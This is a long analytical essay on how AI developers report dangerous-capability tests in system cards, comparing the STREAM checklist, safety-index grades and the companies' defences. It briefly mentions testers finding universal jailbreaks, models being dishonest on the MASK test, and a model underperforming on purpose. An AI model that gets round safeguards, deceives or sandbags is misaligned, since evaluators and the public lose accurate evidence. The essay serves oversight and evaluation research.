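Outsiders can check claims about safeguards more easily than claims about capabilities, because they can attack the released product but usually can't test the unrestricted version that companies use for capability tests. Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, its term for this kind of attack, and acknowledged that testers had already found a few potentially effective ones. It claimed only that its protections made such attacks much harder to find.

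Security against theft is much harder to check, and it matters because someone who steals a model can run it without the company's filters. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's card had only one paragraph on security, which lacked substance, and didn't make clear whether the company claimed to meet its own High standard. He thought the standard was so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Google DeepMind said more specifically that Deep Think's security was in line with level 2 on a scale published by the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman found that credible but thought level 2 was too low for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

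## A reporting checklist applied to three system cards

Each critic discussed so far had their own idea of what a good system card contains, which makes it hard to compare companies' cards. In August 2025, eight researchers published STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), a common checklist for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Two months later, three of the eight used it to grade the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that none of the companies had stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

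The lead author was Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher. Her co-authors included Luca Righetti, who had written the 2024 critique of o1-preview, and Seth Donoughe, one of the creators of SecureBio's virology test. They started from a checklist that Righetti had made for reading companies' weapons tests, then took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version of the checklist, so that the team could reword any criteria that readers interpreted differently.

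### Twenty-eight criteria

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test is about, which scores would matter, what a question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who or what marked the answers, how far the markers agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards and what help |
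| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their margins of error, the results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

A company gets 0.5 points for meeting a criterion's minimum, 1 point for also providing the further details, and 0 otherwise. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are only for tests graded by people and others only for tests graded automatically, and the baseline criteria are split in a similar way.

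The information has to be in the card itself. A company gets no credit for a human baseline that its card omits, even if anyone could look it up in the original research paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. A company can keep sensitive details secret without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government testing institute, that publicly vouches for them.

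McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, including one about how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. They added the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

### The two criteria about danger lines

Two of the 28 criteria cover the omission the critics complained about. Criterion 1(ii) concerns what a single test can show, and criterion 6(ii) concerns the company's overall conclusion.

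| | 1(ii), for each test | 6(ii), for the overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | State whether the model's score could be strong evidence that it has or lacks the capability. If the test isn't central to the safety assessment, say so | State which test results or other evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion |
| Full point | Also give the score ranges that would indicate the capability is present or absent, justify them briefly, and state whether the company set them before or after running the test. Disclose any difference from how the test's designer interprets scores | Also state whether the company registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party |

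As an exception under criterion 1(ii), a company can earn the full point for a test that contributes little to the safety assessment just by saying so. Anthropic could have done this for any biology test that didn't affect the verdict on Sonnet 4.

Both criteria require a company to state whether it chose its danger line in advance, so a company that admits to choosing it afterwards can still get full marks. This fits a standard for reporting, because readers who know that a company picked its line after seeing the score can give the line less weight.

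McCaslin and colleagues illustrate 1(ii) with the invented laboratory troubleshooting test described earlier, where a score below the undergraduates' 60% rules out expert-level skill. They argue that answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone at a real bench, so a model that does worse than novices on the easier task clearly lacks expert-level skill at the harder one. Righetti applied the same asymmetric reasoning to o1-preview.

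The invented company also discloses a weakness in its test. About 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would never use. Suppose a model can only guess on those questions and gets 20% of them right, but gets 76% of the others right. Its total score is about 59%, so the company would rule out the danger even though the model does well on the questions that bear on an attack. Because the company disclosed the weakness, readers can spot this problem and ask for the two scores separately.

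For 6(ii), the example is a rule that combines several kinds of evidence. The company tells the British and American government testing institutes, before it begins, that it will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model than without it.
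- Testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing shows a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

These numbers are also made up, but applying them to a real model shows why such a rule is useful. Opus 4 beat the human experts on the virology questions and the human baseline on most of LAB-Bench, so it would meet the benchmark condition. In Anthropic's planning trial, people scored 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it, a gain of 38 points, which is above the 30-point threshold. If those people count as novices, Opus 4 would also meet the uplift condition and be one condition short of the higher tier. Sonnet 4's gain was 17 points, well below the threshold. Readers can check this arithmetic themselves, and those who think 30 points is too lenient can propose a different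 number.

### Grading three cards that came before the checklist

To apply STREAM, Reed and colleagues chose one card each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and their cards were among the most detailed available. The cards came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades don't show how well the companies followed the standard.

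Two of the authors independently rated most of the tests and wrote down a reason for each rating. All three then met and settled disagreements, mostly by consensus but occasionally by majority vote. They sent each company's safety team a summary of the company's draft ratings and considered any objections before finalising the ratings. A few days after the paper came out, Reed and colleagues added a spreadsheet with the detailed assessments.

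The table shows how many criteria the companies at least partly met on some of their tests. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, these are the best results for any test in the card.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on making a biological threat | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
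| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, weapons knowledge questions | 5 of 19 on each |

(The 20 and the 23 may be the wrong way round. Under STREAM's rules, 23 criteria apply to a written test with a human baseline, like ProtocolQA, and 20 to a multiple-choice one, like LAB-Bench. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic met about half.)

OpenAI and Anthropic score about equally on their best-reported tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had rated Anthropic's biology reporting as more detailed than OpenAI's. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic described many more tests, which can make its reporting more detailed overall even if it didn't report any single test more fully.

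A high STREAM score means that a company reported an evaluation well, not that the result helps rule out danger. Anthropic's best-reported biology benchmark was LAB-Bench, which the company had already stopped using for that purpose.

The results look better when the three cards are pooled. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, at least one company satisfied the criterion at least partly on at least one test, and for eight of those a company satisfied it fully. The companies could fix many of their omissions by copying each other. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, for example, but Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no labelled intervals. A reader needs both to judge whether a model outperformed the experts or scored higher by chance.

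No company met the other seven criteria on any test. They included example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions.

Reed and colleagues use Anthropic's 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge to show why example questions matter. Anthropic described the topic but didn't print a question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts, plan an experiment or give fine technical detail. This also makes the danger line hard to judge, because matching experts on 27 questions would be less worrying if the questions came from a textbook than if they covered problems that only weapons scientists run into. OpenAI had shown in a 2024 biology study that a company can print a question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

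### Which company came closest to a danger line?

One passage in the paper lists "example benchmark questions (criterion 1.ii)" among the criteria that no card met, but example questions are 1(iii) in the checklist. Because the number is a slip, the passage is not evidence that every card also failed 1(ii), which covers stating what result would indicate danger.

On a plain reading of 1(ii), Anthropic did best. For its long virology tasks, it gave a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%, which is most of what the full point requires. OpenAI gave human scores for three of its four biology tests but no score that would have counted as strong evidence either way. Google DeepMind wrote that the knowledge in its tests was necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. Readers can tell from this that a high score doesn't prove danger, but not how low a score would have to be to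 rule it out.

All three system cards failed on 6(ii), for somewhat different reasons. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already had indicative thresholds and only needed to publish them. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a verdict. Opus 4 had crossed the rule-in line on one of the virology tasks, but that did not settle the verdict, so readers needed to know what else would have been required.

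### What the grades can't tell you

Three cards from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues warn that the cards may not represent current practice, or even the companies that wrote them. It seemed to them that reporting had become more detailed over time. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. Time was short, so only one author did the initial rating of the Gemini card, which got the lowest grades, but all three then reviewed it together.

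A bigger limitation is that version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks. Reed and colleagues therefore didn't grade the trials with human participants or the open-ended questioning by experts. These were probably the most important evidence in two of the three cards. Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 4 seems to have depended on the planning trial, and Google DeepMind can't have based its verdict on multiple-choice tests on which its model roughly matched or beat the experts. (Criterion 6(ii) does reach this evidence, because it concerns the overall conclusion.)

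McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on reporting human trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. Many interviewees thought that written tasks, such as planning an attack, were a highly dubious substitute for real-world tasks. Anthropic's planning trial used a written task of this kind. Better reporting would have explained the trial's puzzling 125% danger line, but it wouldn't have answered that objection.

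The checklist also gives every criterion the same weight, so stating how many questions a test has earns as much as stating which score would indicate danger. A company could collect 18 of the 20 points available for a multiple-choice test without saying what result would have worried it. The total is therefore a poor guide to this omission, and the separate scores for 1(ii) and 6(ii) are a better one.

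A good grade also doesn't mean that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues state that a company can satisfy STREAM while running badly flawed tests, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws. A company could get the full point on 1(ii) for a danger line that hardly any human expert would reach, if it printed the line, briefly justified it and said when it was set. A bad grade, likewise, isn't evidence that a model is dangerous.

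### An indicative list, published in advance

On AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman had asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and "what would change their mind", and added, "That should be easy." McCaslin and colleagues' reporting template makes such a statement easy to write, because it supplies a sentence about the results that would have merited a higher risk level and leaves a blank for the company to fill in.

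It is hard to decide which result would indicate danger. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to weigh all their evidence together instead of following a fixed rule, since nobody is sure how much each test should count. A company that commits to a rule could have to follow it even if it turns out to be a bad one.

As a compromise, STREAM proposes that a company publish, before testing, an *indicative* set of results that could signal a substantially higher risk than it expects. The list wouldn't bind the company, which should revise its interpretation as it learns more and openly acknowledge any change.

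Suppose OpenAI had announced before testing o3 that it expected the model to fall below High, but would reconsider if the model scored above the 80th-percentile expert on two biology tests. The results would have met that condition. Every version of o3 beat that standard on the tacit knowledge test, and SecureBio found that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI could still have kept o3 below High, perhaps because it put more trust in ProtocolQA, on which most versions scored below the median scientist. But it would have had to state its reason in writing, and readers could have disputed it.

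A company could revise a non-binding list whenever the results are inconvenient, but it would have to do so publicly. One revision might well be a sensible response to a flawed test, but a company that raised its thresholds for three models in a row would look as if it were changing the standard to suit its results. McCaslin and colleagues compare the approach with other sciences, where many researchers began registering their plans in advance after many published findings failed to replicate. Those researchers can still depart from their plans, and readers can see when they do.

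The list could also be a security problem if it revealed which abilities matter most to an attacker. STREAM allows a company to register its criteria privately with a credible third party, such as a government testing institute. The public would then have to rely on that body to report whether the company kept to its criteria, which is worse than being able to check directly but much better than having no check at all.

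### Reporting since STREAM

It is hard to tell how much STREAM has influenced reporting since August 2025, partly because governments were working on similar guidance. In February, the American standards agency NIST reported that its AI centre had released draft best practices for automated benchmarks for public comment (NIST, 2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what a test is for and which uses it should inform, and to document their methods. This advice resembles STREAM's criteria on threat relevance and test construction. But a company can explain what a test is for without stating which result would change its decision.

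Outside testers can report a result well in a few lines. SecureBio reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the virology test over at least ten runs, refused no questions and outscored every human expert who took the test. The margin presumably reflects variation between runs. With a few hundred questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions would be closer to three points. After a result like this, the test can't rule out expert-level troubleshooting, however well the tester reports it.

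Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro came out three months after STREAM. In *Gemini 3*, Mowshowitz called the report "highly frustrating to read" because it repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He didn't dispute the report's verdict, since he didn't think the model posed a frontier safety problem.

In its June 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model built on GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the results of the biological and chemical tests met its threshold for High and fell below its threshold for Critical. That verdict is clear, but under criterion 6(ii), a card must also state which results would have put the model in a different category.

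## How company rankings graded the missing criteria

Reed and colleagues could mark a company separately on whether it stated what result would indicate danger. Other graders rate whole companies or whole safety policies, so failing to state this is one fault among dozens. A company can therefore get a respectable grade without saying what result would indicate danger.

### Six indicators and one letter

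In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded seven AI companies from A+ to F in six areas. The relevant area, Risk Assessment, has six indicators. Three concern the company's own dangerous capability tests, its account of how it elicited the model's capabilities, and its uplift trials with people. The other three concern outsiders who review the tests, try the model before release, or earn rewards for finding flaws. No indicator covers whether the company stated a result that would rule a danger in or out.

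The Institute's staff gather the evidence, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for the whole area and can weigh the indicators however they like. The Institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

It published a winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) that December and the *AI Safety Index* (2026) the following July. The table shows the Risk Assessment grades.

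| Edition | Models covered | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | C+ | C | C- |
| Winter 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | B | B | C+ |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C+ | C+ |

A company's letter grade reveals little about why reviewers marked it down. Suppose five reviewers all think a company deserves a B, worth 3.0, but two of them lower their grade to a C, worth 2.0, because its system card doesn't state what result would indicate danger. The average falls to 2.6, which the Institute would publish as a C+. The company would have received the same C+ if those two reviewers had lowered their grades because of its bug bounties.

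The letter grades mostly separate companies that test for dangerous capabilities from those that don't. Not stating what result would indicate danger is a small fault compared with not testing or not publishing a card. In summer 2025, the Institute found substantive testing at only three of the seven companies. It gave an F to xAI, which had published no relevant card for its Grok 3 model.

Companies' grades don't seem to have tracked whether they disclosed what results would indicate danger. For winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers an evidence table that mentions "rule-in/out thresholds" for Claude Sonnet 4.5's biology tests. The entry for GPT-5 mentions human baselines but no thresholds, although OpenAI's card included one for TroubleshootingBench. Both companies got a B.

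By July 2026 the positions had reversed. The new table shows that OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 below Critical in biology partly because its scores fell under numerical thresholds set in advance. It lists no such thresholds for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies got a C+. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI slightly ahead in this area, but attributed the lead to its broader set of tests and its variety of outside testers.

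Google DeepMind's rise from C- to C+ is also hard to interpret, because both grades covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summer evidence came mainly from the May card, while the winter evidence also included Google's longer technical report from June. Google had answered the Institute's survey for the first time in 2025, and two new reviewers had joined the panel. Any of these changes could explain the better grade, but Google still kept the values of its alert thresholds secret.

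In July 2026 the Institute listed three failings that nearly every company shared: no uplift trials on the models it assessed, almost no independent review of tests, and too little attention to risks from models used inside the company. The list didn't include failing to state what test result would indicate danger. The complaint about uplift trials depends on which model the Institute picks. Anthropic had run two such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, but the index covered Opus 4.7, on which Anthropic ran none.

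A more likely explanation than leniency is that the grading sheet had no item on what result would indicate danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns, so the reviewers are unlikely to have simply been lenient.

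### The reviewer who found the reasoning "usually absent"

In summer 2025, one reviewer made much the same complaint as the card critics. The Future of Life Institute reported the reviewer's finding that the reasoning linking a test to a risk, along with its limitations, was "usually absent". The reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

The Institute gave matching advice only to Anthropic, which had the best grade, telling it to explain in its cards exactly how each test relates to a risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fewer danger thresholds than Anthropic, but the Institute advised them on other matters, such as rebuilding OpenAI's safety team and publishing Google's results for models without safeguards.

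The reviewer's complaint covers more than a missing rule-out criterion. A company could explain at length why a virology quiz matters without saying which score would concern it, or it could publish a score without a sensible explanation, as Anthropic did with the fivefold uplift in its bioweapons planning trial.

That trial shows a weakness in grading companies by which tests they run. The Institute said Anthropic led on risk assessment partly because it had run the only bio-risk trials with human participants. Anthropic deserved credit for that, but the trial's upper danger line was equivalent to a score of 125%, and the Institute didn't mention this problem in its summary of the results.

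In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute came closest to naming the omission, but in a different area of the index, Safety Frameworks. It wrote that thresholds were "rarely quantitative", which left the public little chance to scrutinise what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Critics of system cards make almost exactly the same complaint, but the institute was describing the companies' policies.

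Even there, the fault didn't stop a company from doing fairly well. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which the Institute advised it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. (The reviewers also thought Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by weakening its commitment to pause.)

xAI had the opposite problem. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited it with quantitative thresholds, but gave its framework only a D+. The framework covered few risks and didn't specify what xAI would do if a model crossed a threshold. By July 2026 the grade was a D. That seems fair, since a number that triggers nothing is of little use. But it means that a company with numerical thresholds got a much worse grade than one that mostly uses words, so nobody should read these letters as a measure of how clearly a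 company states its danger lines.

The index also can't distinguish a secret criterion from one that doesn't exist. The Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Google DeepMind, for example, has alert thresholds but withholds the numbers. The same numbers would be missing from the public evidence if a company had never set any thresholds, but its staff would be much less able to notice danger.

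### Verdicts and reasons in the evidence tables

The Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers see, which is more useful on this question than the letter grades. For July 2026, it recorded each company's verdict on a danger and the main reason for that verdict. Only some of these reasons state what result would indicate danger.

| Model and danger | Verdict | Reason recorded in the index | Danger line in that reason |
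|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, biology | High, below Critical | Scores on the tests most relevant to Critical fell under thresholds set in advance | Yes, numerical |
| GPT-5.5, AI self-improvement | Below High | Only modest improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7, automated research | Below the threshold | No sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and the model doesn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones | Partly numerical |
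| Gemini 3.1 Pro, biology | Below the alert threshold | Instructions not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages | In words only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AI research | Below the alert threshold | Average score beneath the alert threshold | Mentioned without a figure |

The two entries for GPT-5.5 come from the same system card, and a single letter grade for OpenAI's risk assessment has to cover both. Readers can check the biology verdict because OpenAI compared the model's results with fixed numbers. But for self-improvement it compared the model with the previous one, which doesn't show how far either is from High.

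xAI reported scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level, so there was no conclusion about its risk for a criterion to support.

The Future of Life Institute's tables repeatedly record that Anthropic has no formal threshold for hacking. In summer 2025, the Institute noted this alongside a "high level of detail" in Anthropic's reporting. Both observations are correct, since a company can describe its tests fully without stating what result would indicate danger. That winter, the Institute described Anthropic's approach as ongoing assessment without a formal threshold at any safety level, and in July 2026 it marked the policy decision "not applicable".

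### A disagreement over Gemini's human baselines

The Institute's evidence also conflicts with other reviews. In its summer 2025 table, it credited the biology tests in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card with "AI (& human) baselines", and in its winter table it listed human, expert and model baselines. But Zach Stein-Perlman had found no comparison with human performance in the May card, and Reed and colleagues had to add the expert scores to the June card's chart themselves.

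The difference matters because adding a baseline can make a reassuring result worrying. With the expert scores added, Gemini roughly matched or beat the experts on all six multiple-choice tests. A reviewer told that the card included human baselines might reasonably have assumed that Google had already addressed this comparison.

Different versions of the card can explain at most part of the conflict. For the summer table, the Institute cited pages 9 to 11 of the 17-page "preview" card from May. For the winter table, it cited pages 12 to 14 of a different file, without "preview" in its name. If Google had added human scores to that file, the winter entry would be correct. The summer entry would still conflict with Stein-Perlman's finding that the preview card contained no human comparison.

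The graders may have meant different things by "baseline". The Institute put "& human" in brackets, which suggests that its staff saw less than a full comparison. They may have counted the expert scores in the research papers that Google cited, or the specialists who judged the model's open-ended answers. STREAM wouldn't count scores that appear only in another paper.

### Grades for policies

Some graders rate the safety policies themselves. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. According to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the summer 2025 index took its framework grades from a SaferAI report released the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C, and Google DeepMind got a D+.

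The heading on analysis and evaluation comes close to the critics' complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) says SaferAI checks whether a company turns its abstract tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. Northlake, the invented company from earlier, might decide to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a biological attack. It would then have to work out which result in its laboratory trial corresponds to that chance, and commit to stronger safeguards if a model reached it.

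But an overall grade doesn't show the result under this heading either. If the four headings counted equally, a company with a B on three of them and an F for its thresholds would average 2.25, which is a C. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C, though their marks under each heading may have been very different from these.

The framework grades are also hard to compare over time. Between summer 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic rose from C to B-, OpenAI from C to C+, and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. In the later edition, the Institute still used SaferAI's headings and evidence, but its own panel did all the scoring, so some of the rise may reflect the change of graders.

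In December 2025, researchers published a more detailed assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. If the criteria had been weighted equally, each would have been worth about 1.5 percentage points, so even a perfect mark for stating thresholds would have added little to a company's total.

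A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. The researchers acknowledged, though, that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept them. Critics of system cards make a similar complaint, that readers can't tell what evidence would lead to which decision.

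A policy's grade can still be a poor indicator of what the company's system cards disclose. Anthropic's Claude 4 card included a rule-out threshold for the virology tasks, although its policy had none, and OpenAI later published in its cards many of the indicative thresholds missing from its framework. Someone who graded only the policies would have missed both disclosures. A company could also promise measurable thresholds in its policy, earn a good grade for it, and omit them from the next card.

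### Stein-Perlman's two projects

Stein-Perlman ran two websites about the companies. AI Lab Watch covered their efforts to avert catastrophic risks in general, and AI Safety Claims Analysis, which he announced in spring 2025, examined the evidence behind their claims about dangerous capabilities. At the time he knew of almost no other analysis of this kind.

On AI Safety Claims Analysis, he compared a company's conclusion with its published results and looked for an explanation of how the results led to the conclusion. If the company hadn't said what would have changed its mind, that therefore counted as a separate finding, whereas in the index an average can hide the same omission.

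However, the findings depend heavily on one person's judgement, without STREAM's fixed definitions of what earns half a point or a full point. Stein-Perlman also described the examples in his announcement as "cherry-picked bad stuff". These examples are good evidence of specific gaps in particular cards, but not of which company reported best overall.

The Future of Life Institute cites both projects as inspirations, but from them it incorporated only AI Lab Watch's tracker of companies' published technical safety research into its grades. The tracker counts towards a separate area, Existential Safety. Stein-Perlman's criticism of the cards has no formal place in the Risk Assessment grade.

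Neither site has kept up with newer models. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Claims Analysis was last updated on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September, before Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were released. The institute had to add more recent research to the tracker itself. Greenblatt, Mowshowitz and METR have since reviewed some of the later cards and reports, but in separate critiques rather than a continuing comparison of companies.

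### Which grader isolates the omission?

STREAM is the only one of these instruments with a separate mark for failing to state what result would indicate danger. AI Safety Claims Analysis discusses this omission separately in prose. In the others, it is at most one of several factors in a broader grade.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who judges | Treatment of a missing rule-out criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
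| AI Safety Index, Risk Assessment | A company's testing of its chosen model | Panel of outside experts | No indicator for it, so it counts only if a reviewer chooses to penalise it |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks | Safety policies | SaferAI in summer 2025, the panel by July 2026 | Measurable thresholds are part of one heading out of four |
| December 2025 assessment | Twelve safety policies | Researchers using 65 weighted criteria | Vague commitments lower the total |
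| AI Lab Watch | Efforts to avert catastrophic risks | Stein-Perlman | Discussed in written critiques |
| AI Safety Claims Analysis | Evidence for claims about dangerous capabilities | Stein-Perlman | Named directly in the analysis of a card |
| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological tests | Reed and colleagues, for three 2025 cards | Separate marks for each test and for the overall conclusion |

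The Institute could record this omission separately without redesigning its index. Its July 2026 evidence already includes a company's decision and the rationale for it. The Institute could add an entry for the result that would have reversed the decision. For GPT-5.5, that entry would contain numbers under biology and be blank under AI self-improvement, and the reviewers could decide how much the blank should lower the company's grade.

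## The general argument and the developers' defences

Most critics of individual system cards make the same underlying argument, though none of them sets it out formally. In premises, it looks like this:

1. A system card asserts that a model is below a capability threshold.
2. Outsiders can check this only if they know which results would have counted against it.
3. The card doesn't state those results.

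If all three are true, the published evidence doesn't let outsiders check the verdict. The verdict could still be right.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have replied publicly to the argument in this general form. Their defences come mostly from policies and announcements written for other purposes, plus a few staff comments.

### Do the premises hold?

Companies often assert that a model is below a threshold, as OpenAI did for o3 and Anthropic did for Sonnet 4. But the argument doesn't apply to precautionary verdicts, such as OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

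The second premise is a bit too strong. Even without a stated criterion, readers can find it reassuring that o3 solved none of Pattern Labs' four hard hacking challenges. They can also add their own basis for comparison, as Reed and colleagues did when they added expert scores to Google's biology chart. The premise is much more convincing for middling and high scores, such as o3's 59% on professional hacking challenges, because reasonable people could disagree about whether those scores are alarming.

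Stating a criterion may not be enough either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. One of their examples is Meta's hacking benchmark, on which a better set-up raised one score from 5% to 100%. A published rule-out criterion would not have prevented that underestimate.

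Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. To rule out this risk, testers need only draw more capability out of the model than an attacker could. Testers have some advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these if attackers steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this approach could work in principle but that current tests fall short of it.

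OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its Preparedness Framework and the o1 system card both treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. To rule out a dangerous capability, OpenAI therefore needs to leave a margin for abilities the tests missed, and readers can't judge that margin without knowing the threshold.

The third premise was true of most of the biology and hacking verdicts in the spring 2025 cards, but never of every test. Anthropic published its 0.6 threshold for research tasks in May 2025, and OpenAI later published thresholds for biology.

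OpenAI has since promised to write down something close to a falsification condition. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a second policy published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI also promises to publish details of its assessments, but not specifically those conditions. If it documents the conditions as promised, at least part of the information critics want will exist inside the company.

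### Weighing all the evidence together

OpenAI's main defence is that no single score determines its verdict. It says in both policies that it makes a holistic judgement from all the available evidence, and gives the example of learning that a test's method was unreliable. An unreliable test is a good reason not to follow a rule mechanically. The company should not be bound by a quiz score, for example, if half the answers in the answer key turn out to be wrong.

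But a company can weigh all its evidence together and still know what would have changed its conclusion. Suppose Northlake, the invented company from earlier, starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and will add safeguards if the chance rises above 20%. The model beats the virologists on the quiz, which doubles the odds of danger. The laboratory trial then shows no uplift, which cuts the odds to a third. The chance is now about 7%, so Northlake adds no safeguards. If the trial had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 40%. Northlake can therefore tell readers that a bad result in the trial would have reversed its conclusion.

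Real companies rarely have such neat numbers, but they can still say which evidence mattered most. OpenAI has promised to publish any context about a model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If it knows what was decisive, it should usually be able to say what would have reversed the decision.

A co-author of Anthropic's alignment assessment for Claude 4, which covered whether the models had harmful goals or habits, gave a better version of this defence. The co-author said the team had learned a lot from improvised prompts and small experiments, which are much harder to write up than large standard tests. An assessment that relied less on readers' trust would have needed to be a few times longer, and the existing one had already taken a huge effort.

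That burden is real, but it comes mainly from publishing the evidence. The company could state in one paragraph what would have changed its mind. Zach Stein-Perlman made roughly this distinction on AI Lab Watch, where he wrote that explaining the results should be easy and listed better elicitation and "hard accountability" as separate requests that would take more effort.

### The science is young

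Microsoft makes this defence most clearly when it argues for qualitative thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tend to use it only for particular risks. For example, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory", and says the same of most of its risk levels for losing control of a model.

OpenAI can't use this defence as easily for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, the three areas where critics most wanted a danger line, because by its own account it can measure them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and these are the three areas it tracks. It puts less developed areas, such as a model's ability to underperform on purpose, on a separate research list.

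Other developers have published fixed numbers. METR quotes two of xAI's conditions for releasing a system. The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These numbers concern how a system behaves, which is easier to specify than how much it could help someone build a weapon. The MASK condition also looks very lenient, since a system that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet it, but outsiders can judge this because xAI published the number.

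Regulators are also asking for more precision. According to METR, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define levels of risk that are "measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached. In its policy for meeting the code, OpenAI says it has "measurable thresholds" for hacking, but describes them entirely in words. A Tier 2 model, for instance, gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Two testers looking for signs of this could easily disagree about whether they had found it.

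The young-science defence does justify attaching a warning to a threshold and changing the threshold when better evidence arrives. OpenAI did something like this in the Astra card, publishing thresholds for Critical biology while admitting that most had been hard to set.

### Secrets that could help attackers or competitors

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about test results and safeguards, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Anthropic withheld some biology thresholds for safety reasons, and Google DeepMind withheld details of the weapons scenarios behind its concerns about Deep Think.

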